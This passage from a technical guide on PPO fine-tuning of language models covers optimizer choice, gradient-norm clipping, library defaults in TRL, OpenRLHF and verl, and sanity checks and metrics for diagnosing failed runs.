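SGD uses less memory than AdamW because it needs neither running mean, which saved 15.7 gigabytes in training Qwen3-1.7B. Its drawback is that the best learning rate depends on the scale of the gradient. On Qwen3-8B, SGD worked well at learning rates of 0.1 and 1, did worse at 0.01 and crashed at 10, but PPO on Qwen3-1.7B needed 0.01. Changing the scale of the rewards or how the loss is averaged would also shift the best rate. AdamW worked at 1e-6 in every experiment, so it is still the easier choice when memory allows.

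The SGD results also help explain how runs with an epsilon of 1e-5 could learn at all. At a learning rate of 1e-6, this epsilon makes Adam behave like gradient descent with a rate of 0.1 for weights with gradients far below 1e-5, and SGD matched AdamW at that rate in most of these experiments. A large epsilon can therefore make Adam much more like SGD without stopping the policy from learning, if $\alpha/\epsilon$ suits the size of the gradients.

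## Limiting the gradient norm

PPO runs on language models usually limit the gradient norm to 1.0. With Adam, the limit is useful mainly against sudden spikes.

### The procedure

For each optimizer step, the program does the following:

1. It computes the gradient for every piece of the minibatch and adds the pieces together.
2. It computes one norm over all trainable weights.
3. If the norm exceeds the limit $c$, it multiplies every gradient by the same factor.
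4. It passes the result to Adam.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the rule as

$$\tilde g = \begin{cases} g & \lVert g\rVert \le c \\ g\,\dfrac{c}{\lVert g\rVert} & \lVert g\rVert > c \end{cases}$$

If a model has two weights with gradients of 3 and 4, the gradient norm is 5. Clipping the norm to a limit of 1 divides both gradients by 5, giving 0.6 and 0.8, so the gradient becomes shorter but keeps the same direction.

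Clipping preserves the gradient's direction only if the program first adds up the gradients from all the pieces of a minibatch. Suppose there are four pieces, and their gradients for a single weight are 4, −1, −1 and −1. The sum is +1, but clipping each piece to 1 before adding would give −2, and the weight would move the wrong way. When a model is spread over several GPUs, each GPU holds part of the gradient, so the program has to add up the squared entries from all of them before taking the root to get the norm.

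Clipping cannot fix a gradient that contains an infinite or undefined number. If the norm is infinite, the scaling factor is zero, and zero times infinity is undefined, so the gradient is still invalid. The program should skip the update in these cases.

### How it differs from clipping the probability ratio

PPO's clipping acts inside the loss and removes the gradients of individual tokens. Gradient-norm clipping acts later and shrinks every token's contribution by the same factor, even for tokens that did not make the norm large.

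A low clip fraction does not indicate how large the gradient norm is. In *Back to Basics*, PPO's ratio clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average because the policy stayed close to the one that generated the data, and turning clipping off made no meaningful difference to learning.

Ratio clipping can also leave a very large gradient. If a token has a negative advantage and its probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.1 since the rollout, its ratio is 100. PPO doesn't clip the ratio in this case, so the token's gradient is multiplied by 100. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a 32B reasoning model with GRPO on computers in many locations, identifies such tokens as a major cause of its gradient spikes and collapses. The training run therefore capped the ratio at 4 when the advantage was negative. Above 4, the token's loss term is constant, so its gradient is zero. Training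 became much more stable, though the gradient norm still rose slowly in the larger models.

### What Adam cancels and what it does not

In plain gradient descent, a gradient 50 times longer makes a step 50 times longer, so a limit on the norm also limits the step. Adam cancels any constant factor in the gradients, so if the norm is 10 at every step, a limit of 1 leaves the steps almost unchanged.

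A spike doesn't cancel, because it differs from the gradients before and after it. Take a model with one weight, whose gradient has been 1 for a long time. Both of Adam's running means are then 1, and each step equals the learning rate $\alpha$. Now one minibatch gives a gradient of 50. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$,

$$m = 0.9 + 0.1\cdot 50 = 5.9, \qquad v = 0.999 + 0.001\cdot 50^2 \approx 3.5, \qquad \frac{m}{\sqrt v} \approx 3.2$$

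The step is about 3.2 times the learning rate. The gradient then returns to 1, but the spike remains in both running means. The table gives later step sizes as multiples of the learning rate.

| Steps after the spike | $\beta_2$ = 0.999 | $\beta_2$ = 0.95 | Spike clipped to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.15 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.89 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 1 |
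| 100 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1 |

At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, momentum keeps the steps too large for more than ten updates after the spike. The spike's gradient alone moves the weight by about 27 times the learning rate, most of it within 20 steps. The enlarged denominator then keeps the steps at little more than half their normal size for hundreds of updates. Over the rest of the run, these smaller steps reduce the weight's movement by the equivalent of about 720 normal steps. Clipping the spike to 1 avoids both effects.

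At $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the spike increases the denominator enough to prevent any long step. The spike only slows the weight down, which loses a total of about 70 normal steps' worth of movement. Clipping is therefore less important at lower $\beta_2$, though still useful.

The same numbers hold in a large model if the whole gradient grows fiftyfold and the limit equals the gradient's usual norm. A looser limit also helps. With a usual norm of 0.1 and a limit of 1, a spike can be at most ten times the usual size. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, a spike of that size makes a step of 1.8 times the learning rate and shortens later steps by about 5%.

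*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that without clipping, one bad batch with a gradient 100 times the normal size can destroy the model in a single step. This is a danger with plain gradient descent, but Adam would limit the step in this example to 3.3 times the learning rate. A single spike does most of its damage through momentum and the slow recovery, and several spikes in a row are worse.

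Clipping also does not replace warmup, because the size of Adam's first step hardly depends on the size of the gradient. But a spike in the first gradient keeps later steps small for many updates, because no earlier gradients dilute it. If the first gradient is 50, the rest are 1 and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the steps are still only 20% of the learning rate after 100 updates.

### Published limits

The classic limit on the gradient norm is 0.5. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) found this limit in OpenAI's PPO code for games and simulated robots, and *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020) also used it. For language models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 1.0 as typical and 0.5 as a cautious choice early in training.

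| Source | Setting | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR Blog Track | PPO, games and simulated robots | 0.5 |
| *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* | PPO, StarCraft | 0.5 |
| *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | PPO/GRPO, language models | 1.0 |
| *INTELLECT-2* | GRPO, 32B language model | 0.1 |
| *Kevin* (2025) | GRPO, 32B language model | 0.05 |

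Papers often don't report the limit. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) recommends clipping the global gradient norm in PPO but leaves the detailed settings to its code. Glass and colleagues list a limit of 1.0 for SFT but don't list one for PPO, so their PPO runs may have used the training library's default. Ray's PPO implementation clips gradients only if the user specifies a limit.

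Gradient-norm limits are hard to compare between runs because the norm depends on whether the program sums or averages the loss over tokens. It also depends on batch size: when noise dominates the gradient, a batch four times as large halves the norm. With LoRA, the norm covers only the trainable matrices. A limit of 0.1 may therefore reduce the gradient at every step in one run and at none in another.

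### Why some runs use much lower limits

*INTELLECT-2* reports that the gradient norm rose gradually during training, even without spikes. In its test runs on mathematics problems, smaller models stayed stable while both 32B models became increasingly unstable. The paper recommends limits as low as 0.05 to 0.1, which delayed the rise and the later crashes without slowing learning much, but did not eliminate the crashes.

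*Kevin*, which trained a model to write programs for graphics processors, had a similar problem. After about 40 steps, the model's answers began with odd variations on their usual opening word, "Okay", and later turned into repetitive nonsense. A KL penalty slowed learning and did not help. Limiting the gradient norm to 0.05 and changing how the loss accounts for answer length together delayed the nonsense until step 100.

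Neither report isolates the effect of the limit well. *Kevin* changed the limit and the loss at the same time, and the new loss divides by a constant instead of each answer's length, which can itself change the gradient norm. *INTELLECT-2* describes the benefit of low limits without comparing scores at several values. Both started from QwQ-32B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning. *INTELLECT-2* found QwQ-32B less stable than another 32B model built on the same pretrained base, and suggests that the earlier reinforcement learning may be the cause. This evidence supports trying a low limit on a similar model, but not making 0.1 the default.

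The reported benefit is somewhat surprising because Adam cancels any constant scaling of the gradient. Once a limit is low enough to clip every step, lowering it further has no effect except through Adam's epsilon. Such a limit gives every minibatch a gradient of the same length. This could help when the norm rises faster than Adam's second-moment estimate, because Adam would otherwise take steps that are too long. It also stops minibatches with large gradients from dominating the running mean.

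Shortening large gradients to the same length can reverse the direction in which a weight moves. Suppose nine minibatches each give a weight a gradient of −0.1, and a tenth, in which the policy solves a rare hard problem, gives +2. The average is +0.11. A limit of 0.5 cuts the +2 to +0.5, so the average becomes −0.04 and the weight moves the other way. In tasks with rare successes, the largest gradients may be the most informative.

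A low limit can also shrink gradients to the size of epsilon. In a model with 32 billion weights, a norm of 0.1 corresponds to a typical gradient of about 5.6e-7 per weight. An epsilon of 1e-8 shortens the step by only 2%, but an epsilon of 1e-5 would reduce the step to 5% of the learning rate. Old PPO settings with a large epsilon therefore work badly with the newer low limits.

### Experiments that change the limit

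Most direct tests come from outside language models, and most found small effects. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) ran more than 250,000 experiments on five simulated robot tasks. Clipping the gradient norm improved performance slightly, the exact limit made little difference, and the study calls the setting "of secondary importance". In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Nuclear Power Plant Fuel Optimization* (2023), PPO learned smoothly at every limit tried, and changing the limit affected results less than changing PPO's clip range did.

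*BRExIt* (2022), which trained agents to model their opponents, compared gradient-norm limits of 5, 3 and 1. The higher limits gave faster early progress, but a limit of 1 was more stable and gave the best final performance. As with learning rates, someone choosing the limit from a short pilot run would have picked the wrong value.

Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant test in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*. They used PPO to train language-model agents to answer questions with a search tool, with and without gradient-norm clipping. Performance collapsed shortly after its peak without clipping, and clipping delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Clipping clearly mattered more here than on the simulated robots, perhaps because these agents act over several turns and their gradients become much more erratic.

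The same researchers also tested their own method, which shrinks an update according to how much of its gradient comes from tokens outside PPO's clip range. Training was stable and reached similar final performance with or without ordinary gradient-norm clipping. The method also averages the probability ratio over each turn of the conversation, so the comparison shows that such a run can be stable without a fixed limit on the gradient norm, but not which of the two changes made the limit unnecessary.

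### Policy and critic

When the policy and critic are separate networks with separate optimizers, each can have its own gradient-norm limit, so a spike in the critic's gradient does not change the policy's gradient. Classic PPO instead uses one optimizer for both networks and computes a single norm over all their gradients.

Suppose the policy's gradient has a norm of 0.3 and the critic's a norm of 4. The joint norm is

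$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 4^2} \approx 4.0$$

With a limit of 1, the program divides all gradients by 4, so the norm of the policy's gradient falls from 0.3 to 0.075 even though it was already below the limit. If the program divided by 4 at every step, Adam would cancel the factor. But the critic's error varies between minibatches, so some minibatches count four times as much as others in Adam's running mean of the policy's gradient, for reasons unrelated to the policy. Clipping the policy and critic separately avoids this, even if both limits are 1.0. The critic may still need a different limit, because its gradients grow with the scale of the rewards.

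If the policy and critic share a trunk, the program can't clip their gradients separately on the shared weights once it has added the two losses. The value loss can then dominate both the direction and the norm of the gradient. Suppose the policy loss contributes a gradient of norm 0.5 and the unweighted value loss one of norm 5, at right angles to each other. With a value-loss coefficient of 1, the joint norm is about 5, and a limit of 1 reduces the norm of the policy's part to about 0.1. With a coefficient of 0.1, the joint norm is about 0.71 and no clipping occurs. Ray's documentation says users must tune this coefficient when the networks share layers.

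A few weights can dominate the norm in the same way. *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022) took a transformer pretrained on images and trained it on recorded robot data. The normalization layer in the first block produced most of the gradient norm, so clipping shrank the gradients of all other weights too. Without clipping, the model predicted actions more accurately but still performed poorly on the tasks for at least ten passes through the data. Logging the gradient norm of each layer, or at least of the trunk and the value head, reveals this problem.

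### What to log

The program should log the gradient norm before clipping. With a threshold of 1.0, norms of 1.1 and 500 both become 1.0 after clipping, so an unstable run looks steady. PyTorch's clipping function returns the pre-clipping norm, so recording it takes no extra computation. The policy and critic norms should be plotted separately.

The share of steps on which clipping occurs is also worth recording, together with the gradient norm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that clipping on more than 20% of steps means the learning rate is too high or the batch too small. It gives no data for that threshold, which is unreliable with Adam. If the limit is 1 and the norm is always near 3, clipping occurs at every step and does almost no harm. If the norm is usually 0.05 and occasionally jumps to 0.9, the same limit never causes clipping, even though the gradients Adam receives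 at those jumps are 18 times their usual size.

It is better to compare the gradient norm with its own recent history. A limit of 1.0 is a reasonable start, and a few dozen steps are enough to see the usual norm. If the usual norm is far below 1.0, lowering the limit to a few times that norm will catch spikes that 1.0 would miss. If it is above 1.0, raising the limit preserves the differences in gradient size between minibatches.

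Slow growth and sudden spikes in the gradient norm also need different responses. *INTELLECT-2* found that slow growth, along with a rising clip fraction, often came before a serious failure, so it can serve as an early warning. In a failed PPO run that Li and colleagues examined, the norm exploded only after the advantages had become erratic and the share of valid tool calls had collapsed, around steps 250 to 300, so someone monitoring only the norm would have noticed the failure too late.

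### A shorter step in the wrong direction

Clipping keeps a run numerically stable, but the policy can still fail to learn. Hausknecht and Wagener point out that the gradient noise caused by dropout still harms learning after clipping. Scaling a gradient shrinks its useful part and its noise by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

Clipping the gradient norm also fails to remove systematic errors. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a case in which the KL penalty is part of the loss. As the reference model's probability for a token approaches zero, the penalty's gradient grows without bound. Clipping shortens the total gradient, but the penalty still determines its direction and the signal from the reward almost disappears, which a lower limit would not fix.

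Repeated errors add up even when each step is small. If a biased critic or training-inference mismatch pushes the policy the same way at every update, Adam takes steps of nearly full length in that direction, however low the limit on the gradient norm. Lowering the learning rate does shorten every step, and it prevented the collapse in *Beyond Precision*. When the norm keeps rising, the next things to check are the critic, the log-probabilities and the learning rate.

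## Checking the settings before and during a run

Nearly every setting discussed so far has a default, so a PPO run can start even if no one has chosen most of them. The easiest check is to find out which values the library will use.

### What the libraries set by default

The table compares three PPO libraries with the Hugging Face Transformers trainer, a common choice for SFT. The values for TRL 1.9.0 and the Transformers trainer come from Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*. Those for OpenRLHF 0.10.2 come from OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* and *RL Training Guide*. Those for verl come from verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language list of parameters and metrics last updated on July 2, 2026.

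| Setting | Transformers trainer (SFT) | TRL 1.9.0 | OpenRLHF 0.10.2 | verl, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 5e-5 | 3e-6 | 5e-7 in examples | 1e-6 |
| Critic learning rate | – | Same as policy | 9e-6 in an example | 1e-5 |
| Schedule | Linear | Linear | Cosine to 10% of peak | Constant |
| Warmup | None | None | 3% of steps | None |
| $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ | 0.9, 0.999 | 0.9, 0.999 | 0.9, 0.95 | 0.9, 0.999 |
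| Adam's epsilon | 1e-8 | 1e-8 | 1e-8 | Not listed |
| Gradient-norm limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | Not listed | 1.0 |
| Dropout | From the model's configuration | No general option listed | No general option listed | From the model's configuration unless overridden |

TRL's PPO configuration inherits the SFT trainer's defaults and changes only four: the learning rate, the logging interval, gradient checkpointing and the number format. The schedule, the lack of warmup and Adam's other settings are therefore the same as in SFT. Reusing an SFT configuration file is riskier if the file sets the learning rate, because an explicit 5e-5 replaces TRL's PPO default of 3e-6 with a rate about 17 times higher.

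TRL also gives the policy and critic the same learning rate, sets $\lambda$ to 0.95 and lists no critic-only phase. Those settings may suit its default answer length of 53 tokens, but they are a poor starting point for long reasoning, where an inaccurate critic does more damage.

Defaults change between versions, too. Hugging Face's *ppo_config.py*, from an older TRL release, has a default learning rate of 1.41e-5, almost five times the current one. Anyone reproducing an old run with an unreported learning rate needs the default from the TRL version used for that run.

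In OpenRLHF, `--train.max_epochs` sets the number of passes through the data set in SFT, but the number of passes through each rollout in PPO. Copying a value of 3 from SFT to PPO therefore triples the number of optimizer steps per rollout compared with a value of 1.

Documentation can also be inconsistent. The July list for verl has gradient checkpointing on and the correction for training-inference mismatch off. The sample configuration in verl's *Config Explanation*, updated on October 1, 2026, reverses both settings. Both sources give the same learning-rate schedule. To match its other backend, verl replaces its Megatron backend's default linear decay with a constant rate.

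The safest way to check the settings is to read them from the program itself. Once the program has built its optimizers, it can print the learning rate, moment decay rates, epsilon and weight decay for every group of weights. It should also print the scheduled learning rate at the first, middle and last planned steps, and list every nonzero dropout rate. TRL's `disable_dropout_in_model` function switches dropout off. A reply in *RewardTrainer Problem* shows how to call it by hand before training a reward model, but recommends using TRL's training arguments for reward models instead.

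### The test before the first optimizer step

Before any weight has changed, the probability ratio should be 1 on every token, and the policy should give each token the same log-probability as the reference model. This test takes a few minutes:

1. Generate answers to about 64 prompts of different lengths, using the planned sampling settings. Keep the token numbers and the log-probabilities from the generation software.
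2. Compute the log-probabilities that PPO will store, with the same code as in training.
3. Run the forward pass of the PPO update on the same tokens, without taking an optimizer step.
4. Compute the reference model's log-probabilities.

For each token, the main quantity is

$$d_t = \log \pi_\theta^{\text{update}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta^{\text{stored}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The same subtraction compares the policy with the reference model and the trainer with the generation software. The limits below are working values, not published standards.

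| Comparison | Acceptable difference in log-probability |
|---|---|
| The same forward pass, run twice | At most 0.0001 on any token |
| Stored and update passes in 32-bit numbers | At most 0.001 on any token |
| Stored and update passes in bf16 | Standard deviation below 0.02 |
| Policy and reference model in the same software | Same limits as for the stored and update passes |
| Trainer and separate generation software | Standard deviation below 0.05 |

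If the differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, almost every token falls inside the usual clip range. Real differences often include a few extreme values, so the largest ones need to be checked separately.

The average ratio is a poor test. Hugging Face advises that TRL's logged average should stay near 1.0, and that values such as 2.0 or 0.1 mean the updates are too drastic. An average that far off does indicate a problem, but an average of 1 doesn't rule one out. For tokens sampled from the old policy, the expected ratio is

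$$\sum_{y} \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 1$$

however different the two policies are. A temperature error shows how much the average can hide. Suppose three possible tokens have logits (the model's raw scores, before conversion to probabilities) of 2, 1 and 0. The rollout samples at a temperature of 0.7, which means dividing the logits by 0.7, but the update omits the division.

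| Logit | Stored probability | Recomputed probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.771 | 0.665 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.245 | 1.32 |
| 0 | 0.044 | 0.090 | 2.03 |

Two of the three tokens are outside the clip range before training starts, yet the expected ratio is exactly 1. The error would show up in the variance of the ratio, which TRL also logs.

### Finding the cause of a failed test

If the test fails, it helps to start from the simplest possible case and add one complication at a time. This works even when the program has several faults, whereas fixing one fault in the full setup may leave the test failing because of another.

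| Step | Setup | What a new failure points to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One unpadded answer, 32-bit numbers, temperature 1, no dropout | An indexing error, such as reading a token's probability from the wrong position |
| 2 | Add the models' own dropout settings and training mode | Dropout |
| 3 | Add the planned temperature | Logits divided by the temperature in only one pass |
| 4 | Add prompts of different lengths | Padding or position errors |
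| 5 | Switch to bf16 | Rounding |
| 6 | Add the separate generation software | Different arithmetic, sampling filters or tokenization |

Dropout is the easiest cause to identify because it makes the log-probabilities change when the same pass is repeated with the same weights, while the other errors in the table usually give the same wrong values every time. A LoRA adapter that starts at zero initially outputs zero with or without dropout, so this test needs repeating after a few optimizer steps.

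**Temperature.** When Hugging Face left out the division of the logits by the sampling temperature in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated. If the stored log-probabilities and those used in the update are both computed without the division, the ratio is still 1 and the ratio check passes, even though the answers were sampled from a different distribution. Only a comparison with the generation software's log-probabilities, computed with the temperature applied, can reveal the error. The error affects runs at TRL's default temperature of 0.7, but has no effect at verl's default of 1.0 unless someone changes the temperature.

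**Padding and positions.** Programs add padding tokens to make the sequences in a batch equally long. With two padding tokens before a one-token prompt and a three-token answer, the positions should be 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. If the program counts from 0 to 5 instead, the first real token gets position 2 rather than 0. GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for every position, so this shift changes its probabilities. Many newer models use relative positions and tolerate the shift, but padding between the prompt and the answer can still affect them.

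Correcting token positions twice is also a mistake. The generation function in Transformers adjusts them itself, and according to a comment in Hugging Face's code, generation collapsed when the program also passed in its own positions. Many programs use the end-of-answer token for padding. If such a program masks every padding token, it also masks the real end of each answer. A good test is to compute one answer's log-probabilities with and without ten extra padding tokens. The results should match.

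**Number format.** Some of the GPT-2 logits that Hugging Face printed are around −111, where neighboring bf16 values are 0.5 apart, so rounding alone can change a logit by up to 0.25. Two passes still agree if their arithmetic is identical, because they round the same way. They can disagree if the batch layout changes the order of the arithmetic, or if only one pass converts the logits to 32 bits. Repeating both passes entirely in 32-bit numbers should nearly remove the difference.

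**Generation software.** Some difference between the trainer's token probabilities and the generation software's is normal. verl's documentation advises using the same number format in both programs. verl can log the difference between their probabilities, but this is off by default, and the difference is a poor measure of disagreement on rare tokens. If one program gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the other 0.01, the difference is only 0.009, but the ratio is 10.

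Tokenization can cause much larger errors. If the program converts an answer to text and back, the resulting tokens may differ from those the policy generated. OpenRLHF's guide recommends passing the generated token IDs directly to training.

The correction for training-inference mismatch should stay off during these tests. OpenRLHF's version accepts ratios from 0.5 to 5.0 by default, which includes all three ratios in the temperature example. It would adjust the tokens' weights, and training would continue with the programming error still in place.

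If the ratio is 1 but the KL against the reference model is not zero, the two models probably started from different weights. TRL copies the policy if the user supplies no reference model, but a reference model loaded separately may be the pretrained model instead of the SFT model. LoRA can cause the same problem when PPO continues from an SFT adapter, because turning the adapter off gives the pretrained model. TRL has a setting for naming a separate reference adapter.

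### What to read once training starts

The first few rollouts deserve the closest attention, because the policy is still near its starting point and each change is easy to trace. TRL's listed defaults log every ten steps and skip the first, so it is worth setting the interval to one. The libraries use different names for the same measurements:

| Measurement | TRL | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL | `policy/approxkl_avg` | `actor/ppo_kl` |
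| Clip fraction | `policy/clipfrac_avg` | `actor/pg_clipfrac` |
| Probability ratio | `val/ratio`, `val/ratio_var` | Not listed |
| Gradient norm | Not listed | `actor/grad_norm` |
| KL against the reference model | `objective/kl` | `actor/reward_kl_penalty` or `actor/kl_loss` |
| Entropy | `policy/entropy_avg` | `actor/entropy` |
| Answer length | `val/num_eos_tokens` (indirect) | `response_length/mean` |
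| Critic | `loss/value_avg` | `critic/vf_explained_var` |

If the approximate KL reaches 0.02 in the first rollouts, the learning rate or the number of steps per rollout is probably too high. For comparison, OpenAI's original optimizer produced about 0.0004 at the start of training. The largest ratio is also worth logging, because neither library lists it among its standard PPO metrics, and a few extreme tokens may barely change the average.

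The policy ratio, approximate KL and clip fraction are uninformative when a program makes only one update per rollout, which is the default in Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters*. The program computes the ratio before the step, so the ratio is always 1, and the approximate KL and clip fraction are zero at any learning rate. Recomputing the log-probabilities after the step shows how far the policy moved.

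TRL's list of metrics has no gradient norm, so users cannot confirm from the log that the limit of 1.0 is in force. According to verl's description, its logged norm is the value after clipping, which would hide spikes. If a logged value exceeds the limit, that description is wrong and verl records the norm before clipping.

By default, verl logs neither entropy nor the KL divergence from the reference model. Entropy logging has to be turned on separately. verl loads a reference model only if the reward or the loss includes a KL term, and both terms are off by default. Setting the KL coefficient to zero in OpenRLHF also disables the reference model. A very small coefficient, such as the 1e-5 in OpenRLHF's example, is enough to monitor drift with almost no penalty.

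TRL logs two entropy metrics. `objective/entropy` sums the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer, so it doubles if answers become twice as long and the policy is otherwise unchanged. `policy/entropy_avg` averages over tokens, so it better shows whether the policy is losing variety. A steady fall in this average is normal as the policy learns, but a sudden fall together with repeated text is a reason to stop the run.

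Anyone tracking average answer length also needs to track the share of answers that hit the length limit. If the limit is 512 tokens, an average that levels off at 500 may look stable even though most answers are incomplete. verl logs this share as `response_length/clip_ratio`. TRL counts end-of-answer tokens instead, and can subtract a fixed penalty from the score of any answer that lacks one.

Reward should rise, but the samples still need reading, because reward can rise while the policy's text gets worse. TRL prints sample answers ten times during a run by default.

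Repeating a run that is known to work helps distinguish a bad setting from a broken installation. Hugging Face published its full command for training a 1B model on a million summaries at a learning rate of 3e-6, along with the SFT and reward models. GPT-4o mini preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model's. If this recipe fails on a new system, changing the learning rate is unlikely to fix it.

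### From symptom to setting

| Symptom | Settings to suspect | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios differ from 1 before the first step and change on every pass | Dropout | Set every dropout rate to zero and repeat |
| Before the first step, likely tokens have ratios below 1 and unlikely ones above 1 | Temperature below 1 applied only in the rollout | Divide the logits by the temperature in both passes |
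| Only answers to short prompts have wrong ratios | Padding or positions | Recompute one answer without padding |
| KL against the reference model stays negative over thousands of tokens | Sampling filters or temperature | Generate with the filters off and temperature 1 |
| Approximate KL stays at zero despite several steps per rollout | Finished schedule, early stopping or lost bf16 updates | Log the learning rate, count the steps and compare the weights before and after |
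| Approximate KL is high from the first rollouts | Policy learning rate, warmup, steps per rollout or Adam's epsilon | Replay the same rollouts with one setting changed |
| Explained variance stays below zero | Critic learning rate or no head start | Freeze the policy and train only the critic |
| The policy moves but the reward stays flat | Rewards that do not vary, or the critic | Compare rewards for several answers to the same prompt |
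| Reward rises and then collapses, often with repeated text | Policy learning rate or training-inference mismatch | Restart from an earlier checkpoint at a lower rate, then separately with mismatch removed |
| Embeddings change much faster than other weights | A wrong learning rate for one group of weights | Print the rate for every group |

Restarting at a lower learning rate can save a run even when the mismatch remains, so a successful restart doesn't identify the cause. Removing the mismatch while keeping the original learning rate is a more informative test.

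### Documented failures

The clearest case of a setting inherited by accident comes from OpenRLHF, which supports using the Muon optimizer for the large weight matrices and Adam for the embeddings and some other weights. Before version 0.10.2, Adam silently received Muon's learning rate of 0.02, which is 40,000 times the policy rate in OpenRLHF's examples. At that rate, Adam's first step alone would move a weight of 0.01 by twice its size. OpenRLHF reports that this ruined the pretrained embeddings over roughly the first 100 steps. The developers found the cause in the code and fixed it by passing both rates explicitly, but they published no comparison of runs before and after the fix.

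There is better experimental evidence that leaving the SFT learning rate in place can make PPO diverge. In InstructGPT's learning-rate sweep, all PPO runs without a pretraining mix diverged above a certain rate, and the Transformers default of 5e-5 is six times that rate. The sweep isolated the learning rate as the cause, but it didn't test rates as high as 5e-5.

A Hugging Face post suggests that PyTorch's larger early updates might cause negative KL by inflating the KL penalty, so that training then mainly reduces the penalty instead of raising the score, but the post does not test this. Large updates cannot be the whole explanation, because the expected KL estimate cannot be negative if the tokens come from the policy whose log-probabilities the program uses.

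Sampling filters break that condition. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The true KL divergence is 0.10. If a filter removes the less likely token, every sample is the more likely token, and the estimate is $\log(0.6/0.8) = -0.29$. The penalty then becomes a bonus for moving away from the reference model. Large updates could make this worse by letting the policy exploit the error faster.

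The choice of KL estimator can hide this warning sign. TRL's default, `k1`, is the difference in log-probabilities, $d$, which can be negative. The alternative, `k3`, is $e^{-d} - 1 + d$, which is never negative and gives a harmless-looking +0.05 in this example. `k1` can be slightly negative on a single batch by chance, so only a persistently negative value is evidence of a fault.

Repeated text has no single established cause. In *Kevin*, a lower gradient-norm limit and a new loss together delayed the model's repetitive nonsense, so the experiment did not separate their effects. When Hugging Face tried to reproduce OpenAI's 2019 summarization work, the reward rose while the policy overfitted in a way Hugging Face could not explain.

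PPO sometimes appears to do nothing, as in *PPO Training does not improve SFT model outputs*, where a user reported that all metrics were identical before and after training. The posted code loads the policy in fp16 and selects only ten training examples. Rounding may have erased small updates, or ten examples may have been too few to fill a batch, in which case some data loaders return nothing. The user may also have evaluated the original checkpoint by mistake. These are guesses, but counting the optimizer steps and comparing the saved weights would distinguish between them.

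### Correcting a configuration copied from SFT

A hypothetical PPO run trains a 7B model with a separate critic. It collects 200 rollouts of 1,024 answers each and splits each rollout into minibatches of 256. Someone has copied the optimizer settings from an SFT run that used dropout because its data set was small.

| Setting | Copied from SFT | Corrected for PPO | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 5e-5 | 1e-6 | PPO trains on the policy's own answers, so a bad step also damages the next batch |
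| Critic learning rate | 5e-5, shared | 1e-5, separate | The critic has to keep up with the policy, but 5e-5 is above all the published critic rates cited earlier |
| Critic's head start | None | Until explained variance on new answers is positive and has leveled off | An untrained critic gives misleading advantages |
| Epochs | 3 | 1 | In PPO, this means passes through each rollout |
| Schedule | Linear over 2,700 steps | Constant | 2,700 was the length of the SFT run, and the best length for PPO is unknown |
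| Warmup | None | 20 optimizer steps (5 rollouts) | Adam's first steps are the noisiest |
| $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ | 0.9, 0.999 | 0.9, 0.95 | The shorter memory adjusts faster when gradients change size |
| Adam's epsilon | 1e-8 | 1e-8 | Suitable at this size unless the second moments show very small gradients |
| Weight decay | 0 | 0 | The usual values have almost no effect at this learning rate |
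| Gradient-norm limit | 1.0 for both networks together | 1.0 for each | A spike in the critic should not shrink the policy's gradient |
| Dropout | 0.1 | 0 in every model | Random masks change the ratio without any change in the weights |
| Number format | All weights in bf16 | bf16 with a 32-bit master copy | Most steps of 1e-6 are too small for bf16 |
| Temperature | Not set | 1.0 in generation and training | Both programs must use the same distribution |
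| KL coefficient | Not set | 0.01 | The library defaults range from 0 to 0.05, so the choice should be explicit |

The learning rate and the number of epochs do the most damage in combination. The copied configuration takes 12 optimizer steps per rollout at 5e-5, so a weight that moves by the full learning rate in the same direction at every step changes by 0.0006 before the policy generates new answers. With the corrected configuration, which takes four steps at 1e-6, the same weight changes by 0.000004, or 150 times less.

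Some of the corrections are less certain than others. A $\beta_2$ of 0.999 would probably work in a run of 800 steps, and so might a linear schedule that ends at step 800. With the copied schedule, the learning rate would still be at 70% of its peak at that step. The right KL coefficient depends on the reward. OpenRLHF's default is 0.01, but a run that checks mathematics answers with a program may need no KL penalty.

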